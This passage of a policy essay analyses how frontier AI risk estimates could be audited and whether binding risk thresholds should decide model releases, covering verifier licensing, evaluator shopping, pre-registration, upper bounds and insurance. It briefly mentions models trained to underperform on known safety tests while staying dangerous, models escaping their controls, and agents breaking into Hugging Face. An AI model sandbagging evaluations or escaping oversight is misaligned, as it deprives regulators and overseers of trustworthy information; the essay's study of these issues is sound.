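| Who can revoke a licence | The state regulator | The Commerce Department | Nobody, because evaluators need no licence |

The U.S. House bill would require two kinds of outside review. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would hire an auditor every year to check whether they followed their own frameworks. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. The bill would bar developers from tying the yearly auditor's pay to its findings, but it leaves rules on the verifiers' funding and conflicts of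 interest to later regulations.

Access is one of the bill's strengths. A verifier could ask for unredacted records, staff and systems, and would have to disclose in its reports any material limits on its access. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time. METR's reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic had no such protection, because both companies could veto parts of what METR published.

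A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have to revoke a verifier's licence if it lost its independence, if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. In the last case, a verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to act on. This gives verifiers a good reason to put their concerns in writing. The Under Secretary could also order extra assessments to reproduce earlier findings, much like the re-checks in Gujarat, but the bill doesn't require a different verifier to do them or set a share of assessments to repeat.

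Anthropic's draft is looser. CNA reports that evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department, though they would also have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. Bullock, whose comments appear on thezvi, calls licensing "the bare minimum". Without it, he expects auditors to compete by offering laboratories the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Something close to this happened in Gujarat, where auditors needed certification, so a licence alone may not prevent it.

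Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, wrote in a reply reproduced on thezvi that the company was "still thinking through the options to prevent 'evaluator shopping'" and would soon propose requirements for evaluators. Shopping can work even if every evaluator is honest. If four out of five evaluators would fail a borderline model, the developer can hire the fifth. The strict evaluators then lose business, and the lenient one can expand. The FRONTIER Act sets a minimum standard for a licence, but it has the same weakness above that minimum.

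Large customers make this problem worse. Duflo and colleagues cite research that compared credit ratings from an agency paid by the companies it rated with ratings from an agency paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. An AI evaluator might have only two or three large customers, so losing one could put it out of business.

State legislators have also turned to outside evaluation. Independent audits are the main difference between Illinois's SB 315 and the laws in California and New York, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. A Massachusetts proposal would require developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported.

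In California, an early version of SB 813, from 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and revoke those designations on grounds much like those in the FRONTIER Act. Certification was voluntary, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before performing audits required by state law, and let the public report auditors' misconduct. Both versions let the company under review choose its evaluator.

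### A central fund or a government tester

Congress could adopt something closer to the Gujarat system without adding much administration. The FRONTIER Act already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them. A larger fee could also pay for the evaluations, and the Commerce Department could assign each developer a verifier at random from the licensed list. Random assignment would be less effective with a handful of verifiers than with dozens of audit firms, but a developer still couldn't dismiss a verifier for being strict. Some expertise would be lost whenever a new verifier had to learn how a company's systems work.

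Supporters of private verification value competition between verifiers. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues that the bill uses the expertise, capacity and competitive incentives of the industry's specialists. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private verification, says it takes no corporate donations. Competition should improve evaluations if verifiers win work by being accurate, but as long as developers choose their own verifiers, leniency may win work instead.

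The government could also do the testing itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a private industry built from scratch. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed such a programme at the Department of Energy. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and could not deploy a model until they complied, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*.

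Government testing prevents developers from choosing their evaluator, but it depends on the government's capacity and willingness to test. The institute examined a framework under which a federal centre would have to evaluate every frontier model before release but could not block its release. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without the evaluation. An administration that favoured rapid development could therefore weaken the system by understaffing the centre.

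### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Anthropic's draft bill would also have auditors work continuously, which Bullock considers an improvement on the FRONTIER Act. He expects later bills on embedded auditors to be more ambitious.

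An outside evaluator embedded in a company may see things that a visiting evaluator probably wouldn't, such as the company running a test seven times and reporting one result, or asking for a second risk estimate because it disliked the first. An embedded evaluator can also object before a model is released, whereas METR's review of Anthropic's February report came out about three months after the model did.

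The arrangement is too new to have a track record, and experience in banking suggests it is not enough by itself. Thomas Curry, then the head of JPMorgan's main regulator, told the Senate in 2012 that about 65 of his examiners worked on site at the bank. They did not stop the bank from switching to a model that halved the reported risk of its credit portfolio.

Evaluators may also come to share the views of the companies they evaluate. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Rotating evaluators could help, and Gujarat already limited each audit firm to three consecutive years at a plant. In the United States, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported mandatory rotation of company auditors in 2002, but Congress didn't adopt it. Rotation wouldn't help when an evaluator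 needs the company's permission to publish.

### Fixing methods and publishing every estimate

A developer that must register its scenarios, tests and scoring rules before it sees any results can't choose among them afterwards. Medicine offers some evidence that this works. In a 2015 study, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart and lung trials funded by the US government. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over the same period, but the drop is what one would expect if researchers had previously been choosing the outcomes that looked best.

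The FRONTIER Act applies this idea to verifiers. To get a licence, a verifier must submit a plan that lists its tests, measures and methods. It can lose the licence if it departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work. The bill doesn't bind developers' own tests as tightly. Even if it did, a company could try several methods in private and then register the most favourable one.

Fixed methods also become outdated quickly. A test registered in January may be too easy for a model finished in June, and the most worrying ability may be one that nobody expected. A sensible rule would let the developer change the method but require it to report results from both the original and the new version.

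If a developer publishes every risk estimate it commissions, it gains little by highlighting the lowest, because readers can see the others. In the earlier example of a company that commissioned five estimates, the lowest usually fell below the limit even though the true risk was three times the limit.

The FRONTIER Act provides a partial safeguard by requiring a developer's report on a new model to include each assessment of catastrophic risk that the developer conducted "pursuant to the frontier AI framework", with the results. But the developer could leave out estimates it commissioned outside that framework. A regulator could close this loophole by requiring developers to register each estimate when they commission it, with an exemption for rough, informal guesses. Compulsory publication may, however, discourage companies from making estimates that could later be used against them in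 court.

### A reference model

A regulator could write its own risk model and require every developer to run it alongside the developer's own model. A developer that leaves out a scenario or picks optimistic experts would then have to explain why its estimate is much lower than the official one. The regulator could also use the official estimate to set a minimum for developers' estimates, as the Basel output floor does for banks.

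The US Federal Reserve already runs its own models in its yearly stress tests of large banks, which estimate how much each bank would lose in a severe recession. For years it kept many details secret, partly because banks might arrange their portfolios to suit the models. Banks complained that they couldn't predict or challenge the results, and sued in 2024. In 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the models and invite comments on them. An AI regulator would also have to decide how much of its formula to publish. If developers know which test scores it uses, they may train a model to do badly on those tests while it stays just as dangerous.

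For AI, someone would first have to build a reference model that experts trust. Jackson and colleagues say that who should build and validate risk models is still an open question, and that progress depends on institutions able to maintain and update them. Mistakes in a single official model would also affect every developer's estimates. If the model omitted a kind of attack, all the estimates could be too low, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

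### Upper bounds

A limit can apply to the top of a plausible range instead of the central estimate. Suppose the limit is one in 5,000 per year and the central estimate is one in 10,000. The model passes with half the permitted risk. But suppose the analysts can only say with 95 percent confidence that the true risk is no more than ten times their central estimate. The upper bound is:

(1 / 10,000) × 10 = 1 / 1,000

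This is five times the limit, so the model fails.

The developer can now pass by making the model safer or by learning more about it. If one study leaves a tenfold uncertainty, and several equally good studies make independent errors, combining n of them reduces the uncertainty factor to 10^(1/√n). If the central estimate stays the same, the results are:

| Independent studies | Uncertainty factor | Upper bound | Result |
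|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | Fails |
| 4 | 3.2 | 1 in 3,200 | Fails |
| 12 | 1.9 | 1 in 5,100 | Passes |

Under a rule based on the central estimate, the developer would have passed after the first study and had no reason to pay for the other eleven. Using the upper bound makes uncertainty count against the developer, which is reasonable because the developer is usually best placed to reduce it. But studies of AI risk often rely on the same experts and assumptions, so twelve of them would probably reduce the uncertainty much less than they do in the table.

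The rule can also block a model that has a lower estimated risk than one it allows. A well-studied model with a central estimate of one in 8,000 and an uncertainty factor of 1.5 would pass, while the less-studied model with an estimate of one in 10,000 would fail. Developers would complain, and they would sometimes be right that a harmless model was being held back for lack of evidence.

The larger problem is that a developer could get the benefit of twelve studies without doing them, by writing down an uncertainty factor of 1.9 instead of 10. Nobody can observe the correct factor, and even honest analysts tend to choose one that is too small, as the review of the Reactor Safety Study found. A regulator could set a default factor of 10 and let developers reduce it only with specified kinds of evidence, such as a large trial by an independent evaluator.

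A regulator could also test a developer's confidence against results that can be measured. Suppose a developer gives 95 percent upper bounds for 40 quantities that it will soon be able to measure, such as how often users get past a new filter in its first month. About two of the 40 results should exceed their bounds. If the errors are independent, an honest and well-calibrated developer would see six or more only about 1.4 percent of the time, so six would be a good reason to demand wider margins. A developer that is overconfident about filters should not be allowed a small uncertainty factor when it estimates the risk of engineered epidemics.

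### Several unlike measures

A developer that wants to look safe can tune a model or a test to one measure more easily than to several unrelated ones. A regulator might therefore require a hacking test, a trial with human novices, an attack on the safeguards by outsiders, and data on actual misuse. Training a model to fail the hacking test wouldn't make it look safe if novices still did much better with it than without it. Similarly, Volkswagen's software defeated the laboratory emissions test but not road tests with portable equipment.

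More measures also produce more false alarms. If each of four independent measures wrongly fails a safe model 5 percent of the time, and one failure is enough to block it, the chance of wrongly blocking it is:

1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 0.19

The regulator could instead require two failures, but it would have to set that rule in advance. If developers are allowed to decide how to weigh the results after seeing them, they can dismiss whichever measure looks bad, as JPMorgan's staff did.

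### Reporting smaller incidents

Regulators can check a developer's estimates against incidents too small to count as catastrophes. If a company says that its models almost never escape their controls and then reports five escapes in a year, regulators have reason to doubt its risk model before any incident kills 50 people. Low thresholds for mandatory reporting also leave less room to argue about the size of a loss or whether two attacks were one incident.

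*Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the FRONTIER Act's four triggers for a report require no harm. Members of the public could also submit reports, which would help if a company missed an incident or chose not to disclose it. An earlier draft of the bill gave developers 15 days to report, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, while the July version allows three.

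The reporting deadline starts only when the developer has reason to believe an incident has occurred, so a company that monitors its models closely will report more incidents than one that barely monitors them, and may appear more dangerous. A minimum monitoring standard would make companies' reports easier to compare.

Regulators also have to make honest reporting less risky. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. An AI regulator could offer similar protection for prompt reports, but not for concealment.

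### Penalties for false statements

Penalties matter most for fraud, because the other safeguards depend on developers not falsifying the records they hand over. The FRONTIER Act forbids a developer to knowingly "convey a false impression" in its report on a new model. This could cover a report that is true in every sentence but gives the lowest of three test results and hides the other two. The government would have to show that the developer knew the impression was false, and the bill has the same good-faith exception as SB 53. A developer that could give a plausible technical reason for a favourable choice would therefore usually escape a penalty.

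The FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, as in SB 53, but each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation. In the earlier example, avoiding a month's delay was worth $4.2 million in revenue to a developer. If a false statement stood for 30 days, the maximum penalty would be $30 million, and a one-in-ten chance of paying it would cost the developer $3 million on average. That is still less than the gain, but much closer to it than the $100,000 expected under SB 53.

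Even a daily penalty is small for the largest companies. A developer with annual revenue of $36.5 billion takes in $100 million a day, so the maximum penalty would cost it one percent of its revenue for as long as the violation lasted. Anthropic has proposed tying civil penalties to global annual revenue, so that they increase as a company grows, and raising them for repeated violations.

Evaluators would face less legal pressure than developers. The FRONTIER Act forbids verifiers from knowingly misrepresenting their findings, but victims of a catastrophe that followed a careless assessment could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is probably necessary, because few organisations would accept work in which one mistake could bankrupt them. But with this protection,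 a verifier's main reason to be careful would be the risk of losing its licence, whereas the auditors in Gujarat were also paid more for being accurate.

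## Should a number decide?

Better auditors and higher penalties would make a risk estimate more trustworthy, but a regulator would still have to decide how much a release decision should depend on it. Under a binding risk threshold, a developer may not release a model whose estimated risk exceeds the limit, whatever else the developer or regulator thinks of it. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act has such a rule.

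### The argument for a binding limit

The case for a binding limit runs as follows:

1. Any release of a powerful model carries some chance of catastrophe, so a society that allows releases already accepts some level of risk.
2. If somebody sets that level before the estimate exists, the developer can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.
3. Limits in a common unit, such as expected deaths per year, let people compare one danger with another.
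4. The stated limit should therefore bind.

Koessler and colleagues point out that companies already decide how much risk is acceptable whenever they release a model, without saying so. But regulators disagree widely about the right level. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. Britain treated a yearly chance of one in 10,000 as unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, while Switzerland set the limit for fixed installations and tunnels at one in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. This disagreement is a good reason for a legislature to choose the number instead of a company, but a poor reason for having no number, because then whoever releases the model decides how much risk is acceptable.

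Setting the level in advance stops a developer from excusing a high estimate afterwards, but the developer can still dispute the estimate, as JPMorgan's analysts did when their portfolio went over its limit. A developer can also revise a limit that it wrote itself, so the argument for setting the level in advance is much stronger when the limit is in a statute.

A common unit is hard to achieve. Anterola and colleagues tried to express company thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons as expected harm per year. They started from an estimate that cybercrime without AI causes $500 billion in harm a year, with a 90 percent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, about a thirtieth of that estimate. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too limited to support any figure. Koessler and colleagues add that dangers can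 be compared using estimates in the same unit, without setting a limit.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also requires that the estimates be good enough for a binding limit to produce better decisions than people would make without one. Most of the dispute is about this fourth premise.

### The argument against

Opponents of a binding limit can build their case from four claims:

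1. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe.
2. The developer usually makes the estimate and gains from a low one.
3. A binding line makes a low estimate more valuable.
4. The line may therefore certify the risks it was meant to stop.

Unreliable estimates matter most near the limit. If the limit is one in 5,000 per year and an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, a model with an estimate above one in 500 fails even if the estimate is ten times too high. A model with an estimate below one in 50,000 passes even if the estimate is ten times too low. Between those two figures, a regulator can't tell from the estimate whether the model passes. The limit can therefore still catch extreme cases, even though the estimates are too unreliable for it to work as a precise test.

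The developer's interest also makes a high estimate more believable than a low one. If a company's own analysts report a risk far above the limit, a regulator has good reason to believe them, because the finding will cost their employer money. A regulator could therefore block a release when the estimate is above the limit, but never treat an estimate below it as enough to permit one.

Such a rule would answer most of the fourth claim, because meeting a limit can get a dangerous model approved only if that alone is enough for release. Developers could still understate their risk estimates to avoid being blocked, but their models would have to meet every other requirement, just as they would without a limit. The remaining danger is that officials might relax those other requirements for a model with a low risk estimate.

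Someone other than the developer can also make the estimate, so the second claim is more an objection to self-assessment than to limits. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the work. For a biological attack, separate assessors could estimate how much the model helps with each of five steps: coming up with the idea, then acquiring, growing, preparing and releasing the agent. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily aim for a particular total. But a modest bias shared by all five assessors would still have a large effect. If each estimate were a fifth too low, the product would be 0.8^5, or about a third, of what it should be.

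The third claim is true, and the behaviour of banks with little capital supports it. But it applies to any rule with serious consequences, and a regulator can reduce the problem by making the consequences gradual. If a developer can sell a model only when its estimated risk is below one in 5,000, lowering the estimate from one in 4,900 to one in 5,100 could be worth billions. If the developer instead paid a fee proportional to the estimated risk, the same change would save it 4 percent of the fee.

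### Letting the number inform the decision

As long as risk estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds to inform decisions but not to determine them. A company setting its capability thresholds would also consider expert judgement and principles of safe design, such as having several independent layers of protection. Crossing the risk threshold could lead to further tests or to notifying the regulator, which might have a veto.

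Koessler and colleagues would allow a company to keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lax, if the model's abilities are very beneficial or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. This prevents a doubtful number from settling the decision, but it also allows some of the rationalisation that a limit should prevent, because a company with a finished model will usually be able to find a reason to distrust the estimates. The exception would be safer if the company had to publish its reasons, or if only the regulator could grant it.

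Koessler and colleagues also expect to rely more on risk thresholds as estimates improve. It is unclear how anyone would know that the estimates had improved, since a few years without a catastrophe provide almost no evidence about how likely a rare one is. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and smaller harms, which would at least test parts of the estimates.

Some critics don't want such numbers to inform policy at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that speculation "gets laundered through pseudo-quantification". They are criticizing estimates of the probability of human extinction, for which there is no record of similar events. Their argument is weaker for an attack that kills 50 people, because there is some data on criminals, software flaws and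 failed attacks.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that numbers make forecasters accountable. Readers can check who was right about progress in AI, but they can't check a forecaster who only called the danger "serious". This is a good argument for publishing estimates, but it applies only to predictions whose outcomes become known.

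Budish (2021), in *AI's Risky Business*, prefers a qualitative approach, in which the people affected by a technology help judge its risks through political and social dialogue. He thinks that computer scientists push law towards certainty because software needs exact rules, and that a risk measured in one place or year may be quite different elsewhere or later. He is concerned in large part with fairness and human rights, which are harder to count than deaths. Deliberation is a good way to choose how many expected deaths to tolerate, but it is less useful for finding out whether a particular model exceeds that number. A well-funded developer can also influence a discussion at least as easily as a calculation.

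### Using the limits that already exist

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) think AI developers should not invent their own risk thresholds. Both work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. They argue that safety-critical and defence systems already have risk thresholds, which the United States developed during the Cold War, and that AI in such systems should meet them. In their view, AI companies and safety organisations have used fear of China and of speculative catastrophes to justify weaker thresholds.

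Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis, thought that in a democracy technical experts should measure risks, while elected representatives and regulators decide which to accept. An AI company that estimates its model's risk and also decides how much is tolerable is doing both jobs.

Khlaaf and Myers West call the weakening of standards "safety revisionism", and their clearest example is the safety case. In traditional engineering, a safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use. The threshold comes first, and the case shows that the system meets it. They object that Google DeepMind's framework reverses this order by using a safety case to set the target. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* supports their complaint about missing justifications. It scored one company's framework zero on explaining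 why its risk tolerance differed from the norms in other industries.

Some existing thresholds can easily be applied to AI. Engineers rate protective systems by Safety Integrity Level, based on how often they fail when needed. The lowest level allows a failure rate between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and the highest between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. If an AI model controlled the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, there would be no obvious reason to hold it to a looser standard than any other controller.

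These ratings fit misuse much less well. A filter that stops 95 percent of requests for help with a weapon fails 5 percent of the time, which would put it at the lowest level. But the ratings suit equipment that faces ordinary faults, whereas an attacker keeps changing the request until something works. Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge that misuse is not the kind of hazard that safety engineering traditionally analyses. They also insist that nobody can assess safety without specifying a use, so their method offers little for a model that millions of people use for different purposes. The British and Swiss limits for 1,000 deaths differ 100,000-fold, so "the established threshold" could mean very different limits until somebody chooses an industry and a country.

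In 2025 they dismissed fears about models acting autonomously as speculative. That view has been harder to defend since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But their argument about who should set the limit doesn't depend on it, and Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators are the most legitimate choice.

### Acting on the worst case

If nobody knows the probabilities, a regulator could try to decide without them. Economists call this situation Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. One decision rule is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

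The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates maximin with a choice between two options. In the first, you either receive $100 or get shot, and in the second, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, under maximin you would choose the second option, and most people would probably agree.

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) uses three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls to explain when this reasoning is persuasive. The chooser must be unable to assign probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and find the risky option's worst outcome unacceptable. Gardiner's example meets all three, because an extra $50 matters very little to someone who might be shot.

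Frontier AI may meet the first and third conditions, but many people would deny that it meets the second. Sunstein thinks eliminating the worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. He gives the example of a technology that might produce $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. Maximin would require banning it, which seems foolish when the worst case is so mild. He rejects the common objection that only someone infinitely afraid of risk would follow maximin, because that objection assumes the probabilities are known. But he thinks complete ignorance of probabilities is rare in regulation.

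A regulator can sometimes weigh a model's risks against its benefits without knowing the exact chance of a catastrophe. An attack that killed 300,000 Americans would cost about $4.2 trillion at the government's value of $14.1 million per death. If a model would bring $10 billion in other benefits, its expected harm would exceed those benefits if the chance of such an attack were above about one in 420. If analysts agree only that the chance is between one in a million and one in 10,000, the benefits are larger across the whole range. If the range is one in 1,000 to one in 50, the calculation can't show which is larger, and a regulator who cares especially about catastrophes has a reason to be cautious.

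In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) uses maximin to argue for regulating AI before anyone can quantify the danger. He replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that governments already act on uncertain risks from pandemics and climate change. He also says that most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or more. That overstates the evidence, since between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers in a large survey led by Katja Grace gave an estimate that high, depending on how the question was worded.

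Tokson is right that uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing, but maximin doesn't support the law he recommends. He praises SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed soon afterwards, as a small step. If extinction was possible without SB 1047, it was still possible with it, so maximin, which compares only worst cases, gives no reason to choose between passing the bill and not passing it. The argument for SB 1047 was that it would make a catastrophe less likely, which is an argument about probability. Strict maximin would favour only measures that rule out the worst case, such as a complete and enforceable ban.

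Banning an AI model also carries risks. Sunstein (2002) argued in *The Paralyzing Principle* that a strong duty of precaution forbids every option, "including inaction". One of his examples was a stricter limit on arsenic in American drinking water, which would cost more than $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. Some economists estimated that every $7 million of regulatory cost leads to one death, because poorer people are less healthy. On that estimate, the limit could cause almost 30 deaths a year. Similarly, blocking an AI model might delay a medicine or leave hospitals without a tool for finding flaws in their software.

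Gardiner avoids some of this paralysis by counting only realistic threats. But someone then has to judge, roughly, how probable a threat must be to count as realistic. A developer that can't skew an estimate under such a rule can instead argue that the worst case is far-fetched, or invent an equally frightening one in which a foreign rival builds the model first.

### The defence of arbitrary lines

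Other writers accept that any threshold will be imperfect but think this is a weak reason not to have one. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in comments on the draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, compare AI thresholds with speed limits. Choosing 65 miles per hour instead of 66 is somewhat arbitrary, but governments set speed limits anyway. The final report also accepts that thresholds impose abrupt divisions on risks that mostly vary continuously, and that they favour whatever people can measure.

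This is a good answer to the complaint that 50 deaths is no more meaningful than 49, but it doesn't answer the complaint about measurement. A police officer can measure a car's speed to within a mile or two per hour, and the driver doesn't choose the radar gun. If the reading could be wrong by a factor of ten, few people would want to fine drivers on that basis. Arnold and Bernardo mostly defend compute thresholds, which are much closer to speed limits in this respect.

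They also want regulators to update thresholds regularly, within a purpose stated in the law, so that an agency can't extend the law to ordinary chatbots. Updating keeps a threshold useful, but it gives companies repeated chances to lobby for a looser one.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. It notes that estimates of rare catastrophes may produce a very broad range instead of a clear line. Comparing the upper bound of that range with the threshold would err on the side of safety, but it would sometimes block a harmless model.

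### Where the discretion goes

A government that rejects a binding risk threshold still has to decide which models developers may release. Each of the main alternatives moves the judgement somewhere else:

| Alternative | Where discretion reappears | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Choosing the test and the score that counts | The score, by repeating the test |
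| Required safety measures | Writing the list and judging how well each measure works | Whether the measures are in place |
| Safety case | Choosing the claims and deciding when the evidence is enough | The reasoning and the evidence |
| Liability with insurance | Pricing the policy and setting its limits | The premium and the terms |

A capability threshold contains a hidden judgement about risk, because somebody has to decide how capable a model must be before it is too dangerous. Jackson and colleagues note that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" are too vague to enforce consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes a company that promised to measure its models' accuracy on biology tests but never said what accuracy would be concerning. The company could run every test it promised and still decide afterwards whether the result matters. A regulator can fix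 this by specifying the test and the score. Most of the remaining discretion is then in one public decision, which is easier to monitor than hundreds of private ones.

**Required safety measures.** A law could require every frontier developer to encrypt its model weights, filter dangerous requests and monitor its agents. An inspector can confirm that a filter exists without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. But a filter's existence doesn't show that it works well, and a developer may install a lenient one that annoys fewer customers. Koessler and colleagues also worry about locking in measures too early, since a list from 2026 may omit the best protection available in 2028. One advantage of a risk threshold is that it leaves developers free to find better or cheaper protections.

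**Safety cases.** A safety case lets a developer explain why its particular model is safe, and lets critics attack each step. It is the most flexible of the four and demands the most from the regulator. The developer chooses which claims to make and may gather evidence for them while neglecting evidence against them. Engineers have tried to counter this by requiring the case to list objections and answer each one. But a safety case can't replace a threshold, because it concludes that the system is "acceptably safe", and somebody still has to define "acceptable". If the developer defines it, the developer has the same freedom that a binding limit was supposed to remove.

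A government could make developers pay for the harm their models cause and require them to insure against it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds considerable potential for insurers to regulate frontier AI, partly because markets are good at gathering information. It also notes that one AI accident comparable to Three Mile Island could devastate the industry, so developers have a shared interest in preventing the most careless of them from causing one.

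An insurer has to estimate the same probabilities as everyone else, but it loses money if its estimate is too low, which gives it a better incentive than the developer has. Competition weakens this incentive because the developer will tend to buy from the insurer with the lowest estimate, much as it might pick the lowest of five risk assessments.

Insurance also works poorly for the largest disasters. If the yearly chance of an attack that kills 300,000 people is one in 5,000, the expected loss is about $850 million a year. An insurer whose policy pays at most $10 billion expects to pay only $2 million a year for that attack, so the premium would reflect less than a quarter of one percent of the expected loss. In theory, the developer would be liable for the rest, but few companies could pay $4.2 trillion. Liability could therefore do far more to discourage developers from risking a $1 billion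 cyberattack than from risking an epidemic that kills hundreds of thousands of people.
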